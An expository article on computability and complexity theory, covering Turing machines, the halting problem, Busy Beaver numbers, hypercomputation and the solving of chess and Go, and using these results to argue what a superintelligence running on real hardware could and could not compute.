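# Computable in principle, feasible in practice: Turing machines, resource limits and superintelligence

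## Turing machines, unbounded memory and the cost of computation

Computability theory is the study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve at all, and complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory solving them takes. Both start from the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that follows a finite set of rules to read and write symbols on a tape of unlimited length. A general-purpose machine is universal if it can run any Turing machine's program when given that program as input. With unbounded time and memory, a universal machine can compute everything that Turing machines can and nothing more.

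A problem is computable if some program always stops with the right answer (for yes-or-no questions, the usual word is "decidable"). This definition doesn't limit the resources the program uses, and many computable problems would take longer to solve than any computer we could build would last. A problem is feasible only if a real machine could have the time, memory and energy to solve it. The difference matters for claims about superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, because such a system would run on real hardware.

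### The machine and its universal form

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) modelled his machine on a "computer", which then meant a person who calculated by rote. The machine works on a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine its next step, in which it may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and enter a new state.

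Turing's first example is a machine with four states and one rule for each. It prints 0 1 0 1 without end, on every other square. In the first state it prints 0, moves right and enters the second. In the second it only moves right and enters the third. In the third it prints 1, moves right and enters the fourth. In the fourth it only moves right and returns to the first.

A table of rules is text, so it can be written on a tape. Turing turned each rule into a string of letters, put semicolons between the rules, and replaced the letters with digits, so that the little machine above became the whole number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. He then wrote out the rules of one fixed machine, the universal machine, that takes any such description and prints whatever the described machine would print. It keeps a record of the symbols on the described machine's tape, the square that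 machine is scanning and its state. To advance by one step, the universal machine searches the description for the rule that fits the latest record, then copies the record further along the tape with the one change that the rule specifies. This is slow, but each step takes only a finite amount of searching and copying. Almost every modern computer is also built this way, with a store for instructions and data and a control unit that reads the instructions and carries them out.

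### A thesis, and why nobody has proved it

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. The thesis is named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who independently reached an equivalent claim in the same year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an effective method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it yields the result in finitely many steps, a person could carry it out with paper and pencil, and it requires no insight or ingenuity.

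"No insight or ingenuity" has no mathematical definition, so a proof could not settle the thesis. Turing wrote that all arguments for it must be "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". The most common argument is that every serious attempt to define effective calculation has picked out the same class of functions. Church's definition used repeated substitution in formulas instead of a machine with a tape, yet Turing proved the two equivalent, and later definitions by other logicians were also equivalent. The logician Georg Kreisel objected in 1965 that this agreement does not exclude a systematic error. A loose precedent for such an error comes from the 1920s, when one might have hoped that the "primitive recursive" functions covered everything calculable. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside that class that a person can calculate by rote.

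Turing's direct argument is better. He listed what a person does when calculating by rote. Such a person can tell apart only finitely many symbols (with infinitely many, some would differ by arbitrarily little), takes in a limited number of squares at a glance, changes one symbol at a time, and passes through finitely many states of mind. Each item has a counterpart in a Turing machine. Turing's student Robin Gandy later complained that Turing had argued "much too briefly" that work on a two-dimensional page can be done on a one-dimensional tape. Others have since laid down axioms for effective calculation and derived the thesis from them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such a derivation convinces only those who already accept that the axioms describe effective calculation correctly, which is another unproved thesis of the same kind.

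The gap is smaller than it looks for AI. In 1980 Gandy set out four axioms for mechanical devices that work in discrete, deterministic steps, and proved that a Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies them, even one with a huge number of parts working in parallel. A program on ordinary digital chips is such a device, so the limit on what it can compute hardly depends on the thesis. The 1936 arguments do not cover whether some exotic physical process could compute more, which is a question about physics.

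### What kind of memory a universal machine needs

The condition "provided that it is universal" is needed because time and memory alone do not make a machine universal. A finite automaton, for example, has a fixed number of states and no other memory. Suppose an automaton with 1,000 states must decide whether a row of a's is followed by equally many b's. There are 1,001 possible counts of a's from 0 to 1,000, so at least two different counts leave the automaton in the same state. It must then give both rows the same answer whenever the same number of b's follows, so it will be wrong about one of them when that number matches either count. Extra time does not help, because without fresh input the automaton returns to an earlier state within 1,000 steps and then repeats the same loop of states.

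Unlimited memory helps less if a machine's access to it is too restricted. A stack is a pile of symbols that a machine can add to or remove from only at the top. With one stack, a machine can easily do the task above by adding a symbol for each a, removing one for each b, and checking that the pile runs out exactly when the b's do. But if the task requires equally many a's, b's and c's, and the machine can read the input only once, the pile is gone after the b's are matched and nothing remains to compare the c's with. This is only a sketch, because it doesn't rule out a cleverer use of the stack, though none exists. *Minsky The Theorist* (2016), a post on the blog *Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP*, gives a more general argument. A program can decide whether any given one-stack machine will ever stop, but no program can do this for all Turing machines (the halting problem), so a one-stack machine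 cannot be universal.

Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine's tape. One stack holds everything to the left of the machine's position, with the nearest square on top, and the other holds the scanned square and everything to its right. For example, if the tape reads 1 0 1 1 0 and the machine is scanning the third square, the left stack, from the top down, is 0, 1, and the right stack is 1, 1, 0. The machine follows the rule "on reading 1, write 0 and move right" by removing the 1 from the right stack and putting a 0 on the left one. The stacks are now 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, which represent the tape 1 0 0 1 0 with the machine on the fourth square. To move left, the machine moves the top symbol of the left stack onto the right one. If a stack is empty, the machine supplies a blank. Each step on the tape takes only a few stack operations, so the simulation loses almost no speed.

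A counter is an even weaker form of memory. It holds a single whole number, and a machine can only add 1 to it, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is zero. This amounts to a stack with only one kind of symbol. Yet Minsky (1961), in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"*, proved that a machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine. The first counter can store several numbers as one, such as a, b and c as 2^a × 3^b × 5^c, while the second serves as scratch space. To add 1 to b, the machine multiplies the stored number by 3, adding 3 to the second counter for every 1 it subtracts from the first. It checks whether b is zero by testing whether the stored number is divisible by 3.

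Minsky read the tape's row of 0s and 1s as one binary number k and called the machine's position x, counting from 0. The counter then holds 2^k × 3^(2^x). If the tape has a single 1, on square 0, and the machine is scanning it, then k = 1, x = 0 and the counter holds 6. A move to the right makes x = 1, so the counter must change to 2 × 3², or 18. The machine does this by replacing each factor of 3 with a 5, which gives 10, and then each 5 with a 9, which gives 18.

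The two-counter machine is extremely slow. If ten squares of tape all hold 1s, k is 1,023 and 2^k is about 10^308. The machine has to count through numbers of that size, one unit at a time, to imitate a single step of the Turing machine. Each further square roughly squares 2^k, so the running time is doubly exponential, growing like 2^(2^n), where n is the length of tape used. The input and output must also be in packed form, and Minsky saw no way for the machine to turn its final 2^N back into N. None of this contradicts the theorem. Computability theory treats the two-counter machine and a supercomputer with unlimited storage as equally powerful because it ignores how long they take.

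### Unbounded is not infinite

A Turing machine's memory is unbounded in the sense that it is finite at every moment but has no fixed limit. A machine that stops after a million steps has visited at most a million and one squares, and the rest of the tape has no effect on the computation. Every computation that stops uses finite time and finite memory, so the tape never needs to be infinite, as long as more can always be added. A device that completed infinitely many steps and then reported a result would be different and more powerful, and Turing's theory does not provide one.

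Real computers have finite memory, and a memory of s bits can be in at most 2^s different states. If a computer with no outside input returns to an earlier memory state, it will repeat exactly what it did the first time, so it must either stop within 2^s steps or repeat itself for ever. Strictly speaking, then, a laptop is a finite automaton. But a laptop with 16 GB of memory has 2^37 bits, about 137 billion, so the number of its possible memory states has some 41 billion digits. (Registers and disk add more bits but don't change the argument.) The age of the universe in seconds has 18 digits. No laptop will ever have time to run through all its states, so the Turing machine, with its unlimited tape, describes a laptop better in practice than the finite automaton does.

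### Measuring the cost

Complexity theorists measure time as the number of steps a Turing machine takes, and memory, or "space", as the number of squares it visits. They express both as functions of n, the size of the input. By convention, both figures are for the hardest input of a given size, which may be unlike the inputs met in practice. This is called the worst case.

Size here means the length of the input as written, so a number's size is how many digits it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* compares two problems. Euclid's method finds whether two numbers share a factor by taking a series of remainders, at most about five for each decimal digit, or around 2,000 divisions for 400-digit numbers. Finding a factor of one 400-digit number by trying every candidate up to its square root may take 10^200 divisions. Both problems are computable,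 and in Turing's sense neither is harder.

A count of steps is a meaningful measure of computation because it does not change wildly between the kinds of machine that engineers build. A Turing machine must move along its tape to reach a distant square, whereas a modern computer can jump to any memory address at once, yet the Turing machine can imitate the modern design in at most roughly the cube of the original time. In 1990, Peter van Emde Boas generalised this into a test of what counts as a "reasonable" model of computation. Reasonable models, which exclude Minsky's two-counter machine, can imitate one another with at most a polynomial increase in time, meaning one no worse than some fixed power, and a constant-factor increase in space.

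Some computable problems take a long time to solve however clever the program, as Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Their time hierarchy theorem states that machines can solve strictly more problems when given sufficiently more time. The increase can be modest. For every k, there are problems that some machine solves in about n^(k+1) steps but no machine solves in n^k, where n is the length of the input.

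The proof adapts an argument of Turing's. A machine D takes the description of a program, runs the program for a set number of steps with that description as input, and outputs the opposite of the program's answer. If some much faster program always agreed with D, it would have to agree when D is given that program's description. But D has enough steps to finish running the fast program, so it outputs the opposite answer, which is a contradiction. D's step limit has to be somewhat larger than the fast program's running time because simulating a program takes more steps than running it directly.

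The theorem gives a lower bound, a proof that every method for a problem needs at least a stated amount of some resource. A lower bound this strong applies to any solver that runs on a reasonable machine, however intelligent. But D's problem is artificial, and good lower bounds are much harder to prove for problems that people care about.

### Polynomial time as a stand-in for feasible

In 1965, Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds separately proposed a line between feasible and infeasible problems. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity*, Cobham started from the idea that difficulty, like uncomputability, belongs to the function itself, regardless of the machine computing it. Edmonds had found what he called a "good algorithm" for a pairing problem that seemed to require a search through all the possibilities. Both proposed that a problem is feasible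 if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. In exponential time, the number of steps instead grows like a constant raised to the power n. Between the two are subexponential times, such as 2^√n, which grow more slowly than c^n for every c greater than 1, though possibly faster than any polynomial.

The table gives running times on a machine that does 10^18 steps a second.

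| Input size n | Time for n³ steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 trillionths of a second | about 1 second |
| 100 | 1 trillionth of a second | about 40,000 years |
| 110 | 1.3 trillionths of a second | about 41 million years |
| 200 | 8 trillionths of a second | about 5 × 10^34 years |

If the machine becomes a thousand times faster, the largest input that the n³ method can handle in a given time becomes ten times as large. For the 2^n method, that limit rises by only about 10, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. In the 40,000 years that the old machine needed for n = 100, the faster one can handle n = 110, and another thousandfold gain adds another 10. Faster hardware therefore helps very little against exponential growth. To solve such a problem, a superintelligence would have to find a better method or get by without an exact answer for every input.

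The proposal to equate feasibility with polynomial time has held up partly because polynomial time means the same thing on every reasonable machine, and partly because the problems people solve routinely and at scale usually have polynomial methods. But it is a rule of thumb, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards it as less well established than the Church–Turing thesis. A method that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, but it already needs 10^100 steps at n = 10. A method that takes 2^1,000 × n steps is also polynomial, but nobody could run it on any input. A method that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps is exponential and therefore counts as infeasible, though it takes fewer than n² steps until n passes 50 million. Quantum computers are a further complication, because Shor's algorithm would factor numbers in polynomial time on one, and no polynomial-time method is known for ordinary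 machines.

### Checking and solving

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of those whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time, given a suitable piece of evidence. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, you are given a list of cities, the distances between them and a budget, and have to decide whether any round trip through every city stays within the budget. Checking a proposed route means adding up its distances, which for 100 cities is 100 numbers. Finding a route within the budget by trying every order means checking up to n! orders for n cities, or about 10^158 for 100 cities.

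In 1962 Richard Bellman showed how to find the best route without trying every order, by building it up from the best partial routes in about 2^n × n² steps. For 20 cities, this replaces about 2 × 10^18 orders with roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can easily handle. For 100 cities, it reduces the work by a factor of more than 10^120, far more than any improvement in hardware could, but the machine in the table would still need 400 million years.

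Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can solve a problem needs no evidence to check the answer. Whether the two classes are the same is the P versus NP question, and the discussion of Boolean satisfiability below covers its status in late 2026. The definition of NP requires short evidence only for "yes" answers. A cheap route proves that the answer is "yes", but if no such route exists, there may be no short piece of evidence that the answer is "no".

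A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for all of them. The idea of a universal machine largely explains why such problems exist. One is to decide, given a checking program, an input and a time limit t, whether any piece of evidence would make the program accept within t steps. Every problem in NP is a special case of this one, because each comes with its own checking program. The notion became useful when Stephen Cook (1971) and Leonid Levin (1973) showed that a plain question about logical formulas is just as hard. Thousands of practical problems in scheduling, routing and design, including the travelling salesman problem, have since been shown to be NP-hard.

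NP-hardness describes how hard it is to find exact answers in the worst case. Some NP-hard problems have methods that run quickly on average, or on most of the inputs that arise in applications. For others, a fast method is guaranteed to get close to the best answer. One example is choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link has a chosen point on at least one end. A simple polynomial-time method always finds a set at most twice the smallest possible size.

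## The Busy Beaver function: what unlimited time does not make computable

The travelling salesman problem is slow to solve but computable. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, is not computable. No program can do this correctly in every case, even with unbounded time and memory.

### Why no program solves the halting problem

Suppose a program H takes any program p and any input x, always stops, and correctly determines whether p stops on x. A program is text, so p can be its own input. Another program, D, can then take any program p and run H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no".

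When D is given its own text as input, it runs H to check whether D stops on that text. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops, so H is wrong either way. Because H always stops, it must give one of these outputs, so H cannot exist.

The argument, adapted from one Turing gave in 1936, puts no limit on H's time or memory. Even with a trillion years for each answer and unlimited memory, H would still be wrong about D. The time hierarchy theorem uses the same trick with a step limit. Extra time does help with half of the problem, because if p stops, running it for long enough will show this. But if p is still running after a million years, it may stop later or run forever. Similar arguments rule out a perfect general test of whether a program will do harm, and an exact implementation of AIXI, an ideal agent defined with unlimited computation.

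### Radó's competition

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a competition between small machines. It includes every Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Each machine starts on a blank tape, which holds only 0s. Some machines halt and the rest run for ever. The nth Busy Beaver number, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

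A two-state machine has four rules. In state A, the winning machine responds to a 0 by writing 1, moving right and entering state B, and to a 1 by moving left and entering B. In state B, it responds to a 0 by writing 1, moving left and entering A, and to a 1 by halting. From a blank tape, it writes four 1s and halts on its sixth step. Every other two-state machine either halts within six steps or never halts, so BB(2) = 6.

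Anyone who knew BB(n) could decide whether an n-state machine halts from a blank tape. They would run it for BB(n) steps, and if it had not halted by then, it never would. Any larger number would also work, so a program that computed, for every n, some number at least as large as BB(n) would solve the halting problem for blank tapes. Such a program would also solve the problem for every other input, because a machine with some extra states can begin by writing its input on the tape. Since no program solves the halting problem, no program computes BB or any upper bound on it.

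BB also overtakes every computable function f and stays above it. Consider a machine that writes the number n, computes f(n), and counts off f(n) steps before halting. It needs about log₂ n states to write n in binary, plus a number c that depends on f but not on n. It runs for more than f(n) steps, so BB(log₂ n + c) is greater than f(n). Once n exceeds log₂ n + c, BB(n) is also greater than f(n). If c is 1,000, BB(n) exceeds f(n) from about n = 1,011 onward, whether f is a polynomial, an exponential or something that grows much faster.

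### How the fifth value fell

Five values of BB are known. A machine with n states has 2n rules, and each rule either halts the machine or specifies a symbol to write, a direction and a next state. Each rule therefore has 4n + 1 options, so there are (4n + 1)^(2n) possible machines, the number shown in the table.

| States | Possible machines | BB(n) | First proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | Radó, 1962 |
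| 2 | 6,561 | 6 | Radó, 1962 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 | Lin and Radó, 1965 |
| 4 | about 7 billion | 107 | Brady, 1983 |
| 5 | about 16.7 trillion | 47,176,870 | Busy Beaver Challenge, 2024 |

Radó thought in 1963 that the four-state case was hopeless for the time being. Allen Brady settled it twenty years later, partly by reading long printouts of the last few machines until he was satisfied that none would halt. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted the next year that nobody would ever prove that no five-state machine runs longer before halting.

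The proof came from the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most of its contributors had no academic post. One of them, known only as mxdys, released the proof in spring 2024. It is written for Coq (since renamed Rocq), a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof works.

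The proof first reduces the number of machines to check from 16.7 trillion to 181,385,789. It starts with a machine whose rules are blank, runs it until it reaches a step with no rule, and only then branches into the possible choices for that rule. Machines that differ only in rules they never use, or in the names of their states, therefore count once.

The halting ones were easy, since a computer can simulate 47 million steps very quickly. For the others, contributors wrote "deciders", programs that each look for one kind of evidence that a machine will never halt. The simplest look for a machine that repeats itself, either on the spot or while drifting along the tape. Most of the rest work with configurations. A configuration is the tape's contents together with the machine's position and state. These deciders try to find a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains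 no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. For example, suppose a machine starts at one end of a row of 1s and can only ever extend the row and return to an end of it in state A or B. If neither situation leads to a halt, the machine will run for ever, and we can know this without predicting exactly what it does. Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had written a version of this method by 2003, in about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. After simplification and improvement, it settled more than 99.87 per cent of the machines that do not simply loop.

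No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so contributors had to write a separate proof for each. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

### Six states

In June 2025, mxdys found the machine that holds the record for six states. It runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10) and 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight 10s. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower of 10s, whose value is the height of a third. Researchers prove rules that each compress a long stretch of a machine's behaviour into one line of arithmetic, then apply those rules instead of simulating such a machine step by step.

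Finding the exact value of BB(6) would require, among other things, deciding whether a six-state machine called Antihydra halts. According to bbchallenge, the collaboration's website, the machine starts with 8 and repeatedly adds half of the current number, rounded down, to get 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. It halts if at some point there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes the tape as two rows of 1s with a 0 between them. The current number is the length of one row plus 4. The other row is a counter that grows by 2 for each even number and shrinks by 1 for each odd one, and the machine halts if it has to shrink an empty counter.

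Antihydra almost certainly never halts. If the numbers were odd or even at random, like coin flips, the counter would grow by half a unit per number on average, and the chance that it ever ran out from a value of c would be about 0.618^(c+1). The counter stands at 12 after the first nine numbers, so the chance would already be about 1 in 500, and it would shrink as the counter grew. But the sequence is not random, and nobody can prove that a long run of odd numbers never comes. The Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a rule that halves even numbers and replaces an odd number x with 3x + 1, is difficult in a similar way. In 1972 John Conway showed that no program can decide where sequences end up for every rule of this general type, though his result doesn't show that Antihydra in particular is beyond proof.

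Progress on the other six-state machines sped up in 2026. The community's list of undecided machines, which counts equivalent ones once, fell from 1,314 entries in January to 608 on 30 October, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026) and a later version of that page. AI did some of this work. In August, mxdys used a language model to write proofs about 20 machines, though reviewers had confirmed only two of them when BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reported the work. The bulletin's September issue, *TMBR* (2026), describes AI solvers as a large factor in that month's fall from 999 machines to 797.

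Dos Santos and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a system built on Google's Gemini models to simulate undecided machines, guess arithmetic rules for them and prove the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The system found exact Collatz-like descriptions of eleven six-state machines that had no previously documented analysis. The machines remain undecided. Their descriptions amount to eleven new arithmetic problems that may be as hard as Antihydra, though the community had not yet accepted them as such.

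### Where the axioms of set theory run out

Nearly all of mathematics can in principle be based on ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If these axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, they cannot be used to prove the value of BB(n) once n is large enough. This follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

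A Turing machine Z can work through every possible proof from the ZFC axioms, one after another, and halt if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, Z never halts. If Z has n states and ZFC could prove that BB(n) = b for some number b, ZFC could also check Z's first b steps, which is a finite calculation, and prove that Z has not halted by then. ZFC would then prove that Z never halts, and so that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids. Adding states that Z never enters extends the argument to every larger n.

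The smallest known Z has shrunk since 2016, when *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson) presented a 7,910-state machine that runs forever, although ZFC cannot prove that it does. Others had cut the number of states to 432 by August 2025, and it then fell to 335, 254, 230 and 215 within eleven days in October 2026. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* links to machine-checked proofs for the last three, all produced with help from ChatGPT or Claude. As of late October, 215 was the smallest n for which anyone had shown that ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n). In November a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), relayed news of a 192-state machine found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but that machine searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, a set theory weaker than ZFC, so it does not lower the figure.

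The true threshold could be anywhere from 6 to 215. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20. When the six-state record rose in 2025, he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his guess, because small machines had turned out to be more capable than he expected.

### One question and every question

The halting theorem rules out a program that is right about all machines. For any single machine, a program that just prints "halts" or one that just prints "never halts" is correct, and the only difficulty is finding out which. Similarly, for any given n, some program just prints BB(n). Aaronson points out in *Busy Beaver Updates* that there are only finitely many n-state machines, so one could run them all side by side and record the step at which each one halts. The last step recorded would be BB(n), but knowing that it was the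 last would require a proof that the remaining machines never halt.

Some of these individual questions are famous. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to how the primes are distributed, has a 744-state machine of the same kind, and a preprint of September 2026 describes one with 120 states. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. If the proof is correct, neither Riemann machine ever halts. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writes that the proof's 17 million lines of Lean passed several independent checks, but that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version was over 250,000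 pages long and still unreadable. Anthropic has since cut the Lean proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi in *AI #196*. Computer checking makes a faulty step unlikely, but experts do not yet fully understand the argument.

A new axiom can settle a question that ZFC leaves open. Adding the axiom that ZFC is consistent gives a one-line proof that Z never halts. But there is then another machine whose halting the enlarged system cannot settle, and the same is true of every further system whose axioms a program can list, as long as it proves no falsehoods. There is also no mechanical test of whether a new axiom is true. A false one may lead to wrong answers about which machines halt, and the error may never be discovered.

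### Proposals to exceed the Turing machine

These limits apply to anything a Turing machine can simulate, including programs that use randomness. If a program that tosses coins gives the right answer more than half of the time on every input, an ordinary program can find that answer by working through the possible sequences of tosses until one answer has more than half of the total probability. To escape these limits, a device would have to do something no Turing machine can simulate, which theorists call hypercomputation.

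The simplest version, which Turing described in 1939, is a machine with an oracle, an imaginary component that answers any halting question in one step. Such a machine could compute BB(n) by using the oracle to find which n-state machines halt, running those, and taking the longest running time. Turing did not suggest a way to build an oracle, and said only that it could not be a machine. Machines with a halting oracle still cannot solve their own halting problem, because the same proof works when H and D can both consult the oracle. Solving it requires a stronger oracle, and machines with that oracle would need a stronger one again.

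An oracle would also be hard to recognise. Suppose a box has answered a million halting questions and nobody has found a mistake. An ordinary computer with a table of those million answers could have done the same, and running a program for any length of time can't confirm an answer of "never halts".

*Infinite Time Turing Machines* (Joel David Hamkins and Andy Lewis, 2000) works out what a machine could do if it kept running after infinitely many steps. After all the steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, the machine returns to the start of the tape in a special state. A square that settled on a symbol keeps it, and one that never stopped changing shows 1. To decide whether an ordinary program p halts, the machine simulates p. It outputs "yes" if p halts and "no" if it reaches the special state. It could also check Goldbach's conjecture for every even number and decide the truth of any statement in arithmetic.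 It still cannot decide which infinite-time machines halt.

To build one, engineers would have to fit infinitely many steps into a finite time, for example by taking half a second for the first step, a quarter for the second, and so on. The 144th step would then take less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, and current physics has no reliable account of events that short. Hamkins and Lewis were doing mathematics and did not propose a device.

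General relativity allows a stranger arrangement, in which the computer runs at an ordinary speed. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, time goes on for ever along one path, and an observer elsewhere can receive signals from the whole of that path within a finite time of their own. Physicists call these Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, and the idealised solution for a rotating black hole is one. The computer stays outside the black hole, runs p and sends a signal if p halts, while the observer falls in. By the time the observer reaches the inner horizon, they have seen the entire infinite future of the outside, so if no signal has arrived, p never halts.

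The idealised solution assumes an empty and unchanging universe. In a real one, light from an endless history would reach the observer in a finite time, with its energy rising without limit, and calculations suggest that this would destroy the inner horizon. The computer would need unlimited memory and power, and the black hole would have to last for ever, but physicists expect black holes to evaporate. No known process achieves hypercomputation, though nobody has proved that physics forbids every form of it.

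### What a superintelligence could settle

A superintelligence on ordinary hardware is a program, so it could not have a general method for solving the halting problem. Learning or rewriting its own code would not help, because a program that changes itself by its own rules is still one program. It could settle many more cases than people have. It might decide whether Antihydra halts, prove the value of BB(6), or find good reasons to accept axioms beyond ZFC. None of this would contradict the theorems, and the AI-written proofs of 2026 are a small start on this work.

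The growth of BB limits how large a number any such system can output. Suppose a superintelligence, including all its data, is equivalent to a Turing machine with s states that starts on a blank tape. If it ever output a number as large as BB(s + c), where c is a small constant, then c extra states could make the machine count down from that number before halting. This machine with s + c states would halt after more than BB(s + c) steps, which contradicts the definition of BB. So the system can never output an upper bound on BB(s + c), however long it runs. Each bit of outside information adds only about one state to s.

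This ceiling is very high for real systems. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would need roughly 16 trillion states at one state per bit, and even a much more compact encoding would leave the ceiling in the billions. The six-state problem is far below that. It remains unsolved because nobody has found the necessary proof about a sequence that starts 8, 12, 18, and nobody knows whether one exists.

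## Solving chess and Go exactly: limits of speed, memory and energy

Chess games have a maximum length, whereas nobody knows how long to wait for a machine like Antihydra to halt. A game ends in a draw once each side has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, and captures and pawn moves eventually run out, so no game can last 9,000 moves. Given enough time, a short program could therefore find perfect play by trying every possible sequence of moves.

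### Backward induction

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A player facing one or two stones takes them all and wins. A player facing three has to leave one or two, and so loses. A player facing four can take one and leave three, so the first player wins.

Backward induction starts from the positions where the game ends and works back to the beginning. An earlier position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. In chess, every other position is a draw. A program that applies this rule needs only the legal moves, a test for the end of the game, and a procedure that calls itself on each position one move later. It would fit in a few pages of code and show whether White can force a win, Black can, or each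 side can force a draw. Most experts expect a draw, but nobody has proved it.

Such a program can follow one line of play at a time and remember only that line, which takes very little memory but means working out the same positions again and again. Alternatively, it can keep a table with one entry per position. With 40 stones, there are 165,580,141 lines of play but only 41 positions. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess has about 10^120 lines of play in games of 40 moves a side.

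### Solved and unsolved games

A weak solution of a game is a strategy that secures the best possible result from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. A strong solution does this from every legal position. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced a weak solution of checkers, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They had begun in 1989 and at times used 200 computers. They worked backward from the end of the game to build a table of results for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forward from the opening until each line reached the table.

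The search examined only about 10^14 of the 5 × 10^20 positions. To show that one side can hold a draw, a program needs just one good answer to each of the other side's moves. Alpha-beta search, the usual method for weak solutions, exploits this. Once it has found a move that draws, it can reject another move as soon as it finds one reply that makes that move lose. If it tries the best moves first, the number of lines it examines is only about the square root of the total.

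*Othello is Solved* (2023), a preprint by Hiroki Takizawa, announces a weak solution of Othello, found with alpha-beta search. As in checkers, perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. According to the preprint, checkers was the last grand challenge of this kind to be solved before Othello.

| Game | Positions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | weak solution, 2007 |
| Othello | about 10^28 | weak solution in a preprint, 2023 |
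| Chess | about 4.8 × 10^44 | unsolved, though complete tables exist for up to seven pieces |
| Go (19 × 19) | about 2.1 × 10^170 | unsolved, though the 5 × 5 board is solved |

The chess figure comes from sampling. John Tromp devised a numbering of 8.7 × 10^45 candidate positions, drew some at random and found that about one in 18 was legal. For Go, he published the exact 171-digit count in 2016. His method counts the positions without listing them. It builds the board up point by point and groups together partial boards whose unfinished edges look the same, since these can be completed in the same ways.

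Chess and Go also provide rare examples of proven lower bounds on computing time for problems that people care about. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n × n board takes exponential time, and J. M. Robson proved the same for a version of Go in 1983. These theorems show how the time grows with the size of the board, but not how much time it takes to solve the ordinary 8 × 8 or 19 × 19 game.

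### Physical bounds on computing

Physics sets a lower limit on the energy a computation needs and upper limits on how fast it can go and how much a memory can hold. In the table, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, c is the speed of light, E is the system's energy and R is the radius of a sphere enclosing the system.

| Bound | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
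| Landauer | at least kT ln 2 of heat per erased bit | 2.9 × 10^-21 J at 300 K |
| Margolus–Levitin | at most 2E/(πħ) changes of state a second | 5.4 × 10^50 a second for 1 kg |
| Bekenstein | at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits | 1.6 × 10^42 bits for 1 kg in a litre |

Rolf Landauer's bound of 1961 follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a bit that could be 0 or 1 reduces its possible states from two to one. This lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy as heat. The Margolus–Levitin theorem of 1998 gives the shortest time in which a quantum system of average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can change into a state perfectly distinguishable from its initial one. Jacob Bekenstein derived his limit in 1981 from the physics of black holes.

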